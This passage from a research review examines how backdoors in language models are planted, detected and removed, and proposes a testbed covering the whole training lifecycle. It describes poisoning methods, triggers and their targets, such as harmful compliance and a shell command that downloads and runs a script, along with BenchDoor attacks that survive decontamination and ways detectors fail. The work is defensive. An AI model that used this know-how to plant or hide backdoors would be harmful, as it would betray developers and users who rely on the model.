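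The perfect score on large language models comes from only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would be perfect about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the backdoored models all output fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. BAIT looks for such sentences, and a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests doesn't have one.

### When good detectors fail

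Detectors often did well only on the kind of model they were built for. The test team ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detector for the December 2020 round did well on that round but badly on the ones before and after it. Another team's later entries carried over better, so the problem was not inevitable. Many detectors also scored higher on the models they had trained on than on the hidden ones. They did about equally well on the test and holdout sets, which suggests that teams were not exploiting their repeated submissions.

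Detection also depends on the strength of the backdoor. An attacker with many chances may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, so the test team also ran detectors on models it had rejected for having unreliable triggers. On question answering, the weaker backdoors lowered the median detector's AUC by less than 0.05. On large language models, four detectors had scored a perfect 1.00 on the official test, but the worst of them did about as well as guessing on 12 models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%.

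Hughes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and others as further evidence that detection depends heavily on the intensity of the poisoning. A detector tuned to one intensity could fail on a backdoor that is stronger or weaker than expected.

Detectors also mistake clean models for backdoored ones. In most TrojAI rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams. Reese and colleagues suspected that some of these models had "natural" backdoors, meaning accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit. A model whose training images show cows only on grass, for example, may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The misjudged models had often received stronger adversarial training than other clean models, though not in every round.

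Researchers searched traffic-sign classifiers for patches that made them misread signs, to see how common accidental triggers are. Large patches in the corner of the picture fooled both clean and backdoored models. Smaller patches on the sign itself were a better test, because only backdoored models had unusually high attack success rates, though not all of them did. Finding a pattern that fools a model is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the pattern works better than those found in clean models.

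### Scoring removal

A removal method can always get rid of a backdoor by wrecking the model. TrojAI's main score, called fidelity, penalises this:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) ÷ ASR before] × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a method cuts ASR from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A clean model has no ASR to reduce, so its ASR factor is set to 1. For language models, accuracy means the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

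One method for image classifiers corrects the model's internal activations as it processes each image. Its developers trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored. It reached a fidelity of 0.97 and left an attack success rate of 7%. Simply pruning weights reached a fidelity of 0.52.

Language models were much harder. In a snapshot of the leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. That fidelity is not far above what a method that did nothing would get. The leaderboard's averages imply that 9 of the 21 test models were clean, so doing nothing would score 1 on each of those and 0 on the rest, which averages 0.43.

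Another entry reduced ASR to 41%, but its models scored 25% on MMLU, about the same as guessing. Its fidelity was still 0.30, partly because the formula doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing.

Hughes and colleagues tested whether pruning removes backdoors from the models in their benchmark, *ToxScreen*. For backdoors that suppress refusals, removing half of the attention heads cut ASR from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. For backdoors that change sentiment, pruning 90% of the weights reduced MMLU to the level of guessing, but ASR rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger. An equally good explanation is that the judge model classifies broken text as negative. Pruning a clean control model by the same amount would help determine which explanation is right.

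Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee complete removal. A defender who finds and removes one trigger in a downloaded model cannot tell whether there is another. Some researchers have proposed methods with mathematical guarantees, such as adding random noise during training, but Reese and colleagues list provable removal as a goal for future research.

### Searching for triggers in language models

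Public competitions have also tested whether people can find triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants had to recover triggers from language models, but Hughes and colleagues note that it covered only backdoors that cause harmful behaviour. In 2024 a laboratory at ETH Zurich ran a competition using Llama 2 models with backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback.

Another 2024 competition tested whether people could recognise a backdoor's trigger from a reconstruction of it. Contestants worked on one image classifier with 16 backdoors, four of them secret. For each reconstruction, 100 people chose what it showed from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the runner-up entry, by TrojAI researchers, 92% of people recognised a clownfish patch but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture.

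*ToxScreen*, released in July 2026, gives the defender less help than most earlier tests do. The defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model and can't be sure that there is a backdoor. The benchmark has roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They cover four target behaviours, including complying with harmful requests and writing negatively about one person.

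Hughes and colleagues first used the model's gradients to search for text that produces the bad behaviour. These searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which produce the behaviour just as well.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

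Hughes and colleagues overstate their result when they say that this method recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. Their list of candidates always contained the trigger, and they inserted the candidates at the position where the attacker had put it. A real auditor has neither advantage. Llama 3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take about 19 million responses for each position. That may be feasible for an important model, but there are about 16 billion possible two-token triggers, and no list can cover every writing style or topic that could serve as a trigger. The experiment shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, but getting it onto the list is the harder problem.

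Even then, recognition can fail. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first barely distinguished the planted trigger. In another test on Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. That is useful when deciding whether to deploy a model, though a badly trained clean model could look the same.

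The paper also describes a way to separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the target behaviour depends on the input and the weights together. Planted triggers usually weakened this dependence more than jailbreaks did. The results look promising, but the paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its methods and uses 0.80 in its results. A fair check would fix one cutoff and apply it to new models.

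The backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, also differed by up to ten points from those of matching clean models. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor this score. But noticing the shift requires a matching clean model, which the defender doesn't have under the researchers' own rules.

### Signals that don't depend on one trigger

Detection would depend less on chance if different backdoors left the same traces inside a model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such traces with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into many features. They gave the same triggered prompts to the original Qwen3-8B and to three backdoored versions, then listed the ten features in each backdoored version that had changed most from the original.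 Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

They then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced ASR by 96% for a sentiment backdoor, 79% for one that gave harmful advice to users in a certain country, and 44% for a refusal backdoor. Suppressing another feature eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment one. For a backdoor planted by editing weights, the largest reduction was 42%.

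The backdoors share some internal mechanisms, but no single intervention disables them all. The five features may also partly reflect fine-tuning in general, since the comparison was with the original model and not with one fine-tuned on clean data. Finding them required both a clean model and a set of known triggers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on features from one known backdoor and report that it recognises triggered prompts for backdoors that were not in its training data. This would help a company screen prompts as they arrive, but a buyer could not use it to check whether a model has a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger.

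Hidden signals in distillation data pose a similar problem, because most defences require the developer to know which trait to look for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without this knowledge. A teacher model generates a dataset for each of several tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the same base model on each dataset. A trait the teacher always has should change every copy in nearly the same way, while the skills for each task should change the copies by different amounts.

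Let Δ̄ be the average change in the weights and S the matrix that describes how the changes vary between copies. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to:

S⁻¹Δ̄

In a simplified case with two independent directions, this means dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the trait's average change is 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill's is 5 with a variance of 4. The plain average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

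The developer can then amplify this direction and see which topics appear in the model's output. Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B, using seven new kinds of task. The method recovered the preferences without any prior information about them, and removing the direction suppressed them with almost no loss of capability.

The calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a way to screen models, not certify them. It also relies on the trait affecting every dataset in much the same way. An animal preference does this, but a backdoor that stays hidden without its trigger may leave no consistent change to find. Other methods look for hidden signals in the data itself. Egan and colleagues cite one that picks out the affected part of an otherwise harmless dataset, and another that compares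 the average internal activity that whole datasets produce.

### What makes a defence test fair

A fair comparison gives every defence the same resources, or at least reports results separately for each set of resources. If one method has a clean reference model and another doesn't, a difference in their scores may be due more to the reference model than to the methods. Labelled backdoored models should also count as a resource, because a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of them from the same attacker.

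The hidden test models should include triggers, target behaviours and backdoor strengths that the defence's developers haven't seen. Some attackers should know how the defence works, since Reese and colleagues warn that such attackers easily break defences based on rules of thumb. For methods that test a list of candidate triggers, researchers should build the list without knowing the real trigger and count it as a failure if the list leaves that trigger out.

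A detection test should include many more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose one downloaded model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 500. If half the models in a test had backdoors, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, so it would look excellent. A benchmark should therefore report the share of backdoored models a detector catches when it may flag only, say, one clean model in 1,000. Measuring that takes thousands of clean models, which is feasible for small classifiers but very expensive for large language models.

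Removal tests need two simple baselines, one that leaves the model unchanged and one that reduces it to guessing. A useful defence should clearly beat both. The tests should also report attack success rate (ASR) and accuracy separately, because a buyer may accept a small loss of accuracy but not a backdoor that still works two-thirds of the time.

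## What would one testbed for the whole lifecycle have to specify?

Parts of such a testbed already exist. Hu and colleagues built a chain that runs from a poisoned corpus through clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, with an unpoisoned model of each size for comparison. Other researchers have tested what a student model learns from a compromised teacher, but they fine-tuned the behaviour into the teacher or told it how to behave. Joining that chain to the teacher-student tests is still only a proposal, as are a common grid of runs, shared release rules and a standard reporting form.

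### Why separate stage tests don't add up

Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results can greatly underestimate how well a backdoor survives, though it would take fewer resources than testing the stages together. In the largest model of Hu and colleagues, the rare-string backdoor had a Pass@32 rate of 0.4% just after pretraining. In a separate study, by Zhan and colleagues, a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model kept a fifth of its ASR through clean SFT. Multiplying the two gives 0.08%, but Hu and colleagues measured 13.1% after SFT, about 160 times as high.

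The calculation fails because a success rate leaves out much of what the next stage acts on. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison for this trigger. After pretraining, the largest models had success rates of 0.4% and 0.1%, so a tester who measured only at that point would have had little reason to distinguish between them. After the same SFT, the rates were 13.1% and 0.2%.

Each stage has to start from the model or dataset that the previous stage produced. The testbed also needs a checkpoint at every hand-over, and a clean twin that goes through the same steps. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) gave a modified model and its twin the same architecture and starting weights, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, except for the modified text.

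### Following one backdoor to a student

Suppose the trigger is an invented place name, Port Vellamy, and the target behaviour is writing in capital letters. The behaviour is harmless, clean models rarely show it, and a simple program can grade it before and after a model learns the chat format. The poison is added during pretraining. The model then goes through SFT and DPO on clean data. Finally, it answers 50,000 prompts, and a student model trains on the answers.

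| Hand-over | Keep fixed | Vary | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus to pretrained model | Clean text and its order; position and style of the poison | Poison budget (none, small, large); model size; seed | Poisoned documents and tokens; ASR and FTR |
| Pretrained model to SFT | Examples, order, passes, learning rate | Nothing | ASR, FTR, near-triggers, ordinary skills |
| SFT to DPO | Comparisons and training settings | Nothing | The same measures |
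| Finished model to generated data | Number of prompts, sampling settings, filter | Share of prompts naming Port Vellamy (none or 1%) | Infection rate before and after the filter; items with both trigger and capitals |
| Generated data to student | Clean starting model; number of passes | Text or probabilities | ASR and FTR, compared with the clean twin's student |

The testbed should add the poison to the corpus after filtering. So little of the text that Graf and colleagues injected survived filtering that a test starting from web pages would mostly measure the filter. The testbed can report the survival rate separately and use it to calculate how many documents an attacker would have to post to get a given number into the corpus.

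The student must start from a clean pretrained model, or any backdoor it has could come from its own pretraining rather than from the teacher. The clean twin is a convenient choice, but it shares the teacher's starting weights, which probably makes hidden traces easier to pass on. A student with different starting weights would be a sensible first addition.

For the last hand-over, distillation, the testbed must specify whether the student trains on the teacher's text or its probabilities. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) calls these text-based and logit-based distillation, and the word "distillation" alone could mean either.

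### Runs and cost

With two model sizes, three poisoning budgets (one of them zero) and three seeds, the grid needs 18 pretraining runs. Each model then goes through SFT and DPO once. The 18 finished models each answer two sets of prompts, giving 36 datasets. Each dataset is used to train two students, one on text and one on probabilities.

Hu and colleagues published the time and hardware used for every stage. The rough estimate below uses those figures for their 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models. It assumes that a student is the same size as its teacher and that training it takes as much compute as a round of SFT.

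| Step | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 | 10,200 |
| SFT | 18 | 630 |
| DPO | 18 | 50 |
| Students | 72 | 2,500 |
| Total | 126 | about 13,400 |

That is about ten weeks on one machine with eight H200 GPUs, not counting data generation and model testing. Pretraining accounts for one run in seven but three quarters of the computing time, so branching late adds little. A second SFT recipe, for example, would add 108 runs but only about 3,200 GPU-hours. Adding the 4-billion-parameter model would more than double the total, because its nine pretraining runs would take about 15,600 GPU-hours. By the same timings, the main experiments of Hu and colleagues, with 36 poisoned models and three clean ones, took roughly 40,000 GPU-hours.

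### Many experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run, on subjects such as memorisation, mathematical reasoning and leaked benchmark questions. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data. The run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters with the same changes.

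One of the ten experiments planted two backdoors, each with its own trigger. The first made the model repeat its prompt and used 0.1% of the training data, while the second made it produce gibberish and used 0.01%. Both worked in the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model, which behaved much like its clean twin when neither trigger was present. The prompt-repeating backdoor also worked in the smallest model. The other nine experiments did little harm to the model's general performance. It scored 55.15% on benchmark questions kept out of training, compared with 55.51% for the twin.

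The twin also took little compute, because a public model had already gone through the first 90,000 of the 100,000 training steps without the changes. Bordt and Pawelczyk only had to finish its training in the same way.

The experiments could interfere with one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution whether its experiment runs alone or alongside any of the others. Checking this directly for ten experiments would require training 1,024 models, one for every combination. Instead, they briefly continued training a partly trained model with the data from one experiment, at a high dose of about 1% of the text, and measured the outcomes of all ten. They repeated this for each of the other experiments, and finally with the data from all ten combined.

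To check the method, they applied it to standard benchmarks, which contain similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interference. They found no significant effects among their own experiments, but the method was unsuitable for one of them, on verbatim memorisation.

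This is good evidence for ten unrelated experiments, but a backdoor testbed would put several similar experiments in the same model. Bordt and Pawelczyk advise care when two experiments target similar behaviours. Their test gave each experiment a single outcome, and the two backdoors belonged to the same experiment, so it could not show whether one affected the other. They also tested the backdoors only after pretraining, and two backdoors that don't interfere at that point might still do so during SFT. Their results agreed with those of earlier studies, but they compared the findings rather than the exact numbers, so interference that cut an ASR from 60% to 40% could have gone unnoticed.

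A cautious version could still save a lot. Three invented names, each with its own harmless behaviour, could take turns at the three budgets:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | None | Small | Large |
| Name B | Small | Large | None |
| Name C | Large | None | Small |

Each run acts as a control for the name it lacks. With one fully clean twin per size, the grid would need 8 pretraining runs instead of 18. But each budget's three results would come from three different triggers, so nobody could separate the effect of the trigger from that of the seed. At least one backdoor should also have a run to itself, to show whether the other backdoors change its ASR at any stage.

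### What small models can say about large ones

Even with these savings, most of the grid would have to use models far smaller than commercial ones. Hu and colleagues found that ASR rose with size up to 4 billion parameters and expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, though they could not test this. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. But the preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models. The direction of the trend may depend on the behaviour, so a testbed can't assume that one backdoor's trend applies to another.

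Training length complicates comparisons between model sizes. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Halder and colleagues found that the relation between poison rate and damage changed during training, so a model's sensitivity depended on how far its training had progressed as well as on its size. Part of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from training larger models on fewer tokens per parameter. A testbed could separate the effects of size and training length by training some models on equal numbers of tokens and others on equal numbers of tokens per parameter.

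Results also vary too much between seeds for precise extrapolation. For the rare string, final Pass@32 rates ranged from 0.0% to 3.6% across the three smallest models, from 0.3% to 9.4% across the three middle ones and from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three largest. Those nine points support a rising trend, but almost any rising curve would fit them.

A backdoor can also fail in a small model because the model is too weak. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiments, the 179-million-parameter model did poorly on even the easiest mathematical reasoning problems after the same exposure that taught the larger models to solve them. A backdoor that required such reasoning would have failed in the small model for reasons unrelated to its persistence.

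Small models are probably most useful for choosing which conditions to test on larger ones. The testbed's operators could publish a forecast for one larger model before training it, then report how far off the forecast was. They should also leave room for "midtraining", a phase of high-quality data that many developers now add after pretraining. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether poison persists differently there.

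### When the benchmark carries the backdoor

Developers have a reason to train on anything that raises their benchmark scores, and an attacker can exploit this. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, from October 2026, describes five scenarios in which a benchmark or its training data plants a backdoor while improving the benchmark score. The researchers tested them on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and open-ended answers, using two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and poisoning 2% to 10% of the data, depending on the task. The table gives the range across these tasks and models.

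| Attacker controls | Developer trains on | Score gain, in points | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Test questions | The test questions | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test questions | Versions rewritten by another model | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test questions | Rewritten versions, without close matches to the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
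| Training data and test questions | The training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

The fourth row is the most worrying because removing close matches, a standard precaution against scores inflated by training on test questions, didn't remove the backdoor.

Developers' incentive to adopt the data is less clear than the gains suggest. For two of the three tasks, the baseline is a model with no extra training, so the gain includes any improvement that clean data of the same kind would have produced. When only the training data was poisoned, adding more poison reduced the gain, which suggests that a clean dataset would have been the better choice. Some gains would also arouse suspicion. After training on the test questions, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from about 59% to 99%. The researchers ran each configuration once and did not study whether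 developers would adopt the data.

The high attack success rates also need a baseline. In the open-ended task, the target behaviour was refusing harmless requests on certain sensitive topics. The baseline models already scored only 50% to 63% on a benchmark where higher scores mean fewer refusals, and the main results don't include how often these models refused the triggered requests.

Someone could easily hide an undeclared backdoor in a poisoning testbed's data, so its operators should let an outside group rebuild a sample of the files from the published code and check that they match the originals. Every file should carry a distinctive marker so that developers can keep it out of their training data. The leaderboard should rank attacks and defences by their measured effects, so that nobody can improve their ranking by training an ordinary model on the poisoned files.

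### Public release or sequestered tests

Projects differ in what they release. Bordt and Pawelczyk published their checkpoints and their changes to the training data, including the poison. BenchDoor is withholding its poisoned datasets and will review each request for its code. TrojAI kept its test models on a government institute's computers and ran contestants' software there.

Releasing a testbed's poisoned models publicly lets other people find mistakes and reuse checkpoints that are expensive to train. It also lets developers tune a defence to the known backdoors, and lets anyone upload a poisoned model elsewhere under a harmless-sounding name. Sequestered testing, in which the operator keeps the models private and runs the defences on them, avoids most of these problems. But everyone then has to trust the operator's grading, and small research groups may have to wait for access.

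In most cases, the target behaviour should determine whether the testbed's operators publish a poisoned model. A model that writes in capitals after reading "Port Vellamy" is a nuisance at worst, so they could publish its checkpoints, the poisoned training examples and a matching model trained without them. They should still hold back some models with different triggers, and at least one training recipe, for scoring defences.

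The testbed can't rely only on backdoors that trigger harmless behaviours, such as writing in capital letters, because safety training discourages compliance with harmful requests but not these behaviours. It should also include a few backdoors for harmful compliance, but only in sequestered models, and the operators should publish the results but not the data. This makes the results harder to reproduce where a mistake would matter most, so a second institution should be able to repeat those runs.

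### Shared vocabulary

NIST already offers common names for attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives each class of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. It also classifies what the attacker controls (including training data, labels, the model or its source code) and how much the attacker knows.

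ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, is organised around the steps an attacker takes. It lists publishing a poisoned dataset and poisoning a victim's training data as separate techniques, whereas NIST would put both under data poisoning. ATLAS is therefore better suited to describing an incident, and NIST's taxonomy to describing an experiment's assumptions.

Neither was designed to make experimental results comparable. NIST's glossary has no entry for poison rate, attack success rate or persistence. A false web page and a dishonest preference label can both be classified as NISTAML.013, although they enter at different stages and need different budgets. The glossary also defines a trojan as a malicious change to a model, but gives the word as a synonym for "backdoor pattern", its term for a trigger, as well. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues state that backdoor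 attacks require control of both the training data and the test data. That doesn't fit triggers that users supply themselves, such as the company path used by Hu and colleagues.

Vassilev and colleagues describe results in the field as "routinely incomparable" because papers use different assumptions and methods. The benchmarks they list mostly cover jailbreaks and prompt-based attacks, and none is specifically about poisoning.

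### A one-page reporting form

The review by Fendley and colleagues is a useful precedent for a shared form. For each attack, they recorded the models, datasets and hardware, the stage of training, and performance before and after poisoning. But they recorded the amount of poison only as a percentage, and whether a study had tested persistence only as yes or no. The proposed form requires counts and results at every hand-over. The example below fills it in for the company-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model.

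| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack class | NISTAML.023, backdoor poisoning |
| Attacker | Can post web text; does not know the model or training recipe |
| Entry point | Pretraining corpus, after filtering, at random positions |
| Budget | About 500,000 documents; 0.1% of 100 billion tokens |
| Trigger, and who supplies it | File path containing a company's name; the user |
| Target behaviour and grader | Command that downloads and runs a script; text search, with a judge model checking a sample of matches |
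| Model and poisoned runs | Qwen3 architecture, 4 billion parameters, from scratch; three seeds |
| Clean twin | One, tested at every stage |
| Clean SFT | About 144,000 examples, five passes |
| Clean preference learning | DPO on 9,369 comparisons, three passes |
| Clean reinforcement learning | 200 command-line tasks, ten passes |
| Single-attempt ASR after each stage | Pretraining 3.8%, SFT 48.7%, DPO 48.3%, reinforcement learning 50.9% |
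| Range across seeds at the end | 37.2% to 61.8% |
| FTR after each later stage | 0.0% on 300 ordinary shell tasks |
| Near-triggers | Not tested with other companies' paths |
| Ordinary skill at the end | First word of the command correct in 67.2% of tasks, averaged over both triggers; clean twin 64.6% |
| Generated data and student | Not tested |
| Computing time | About 1,830 H200 GPU-hours per model |
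| Release | Code public |
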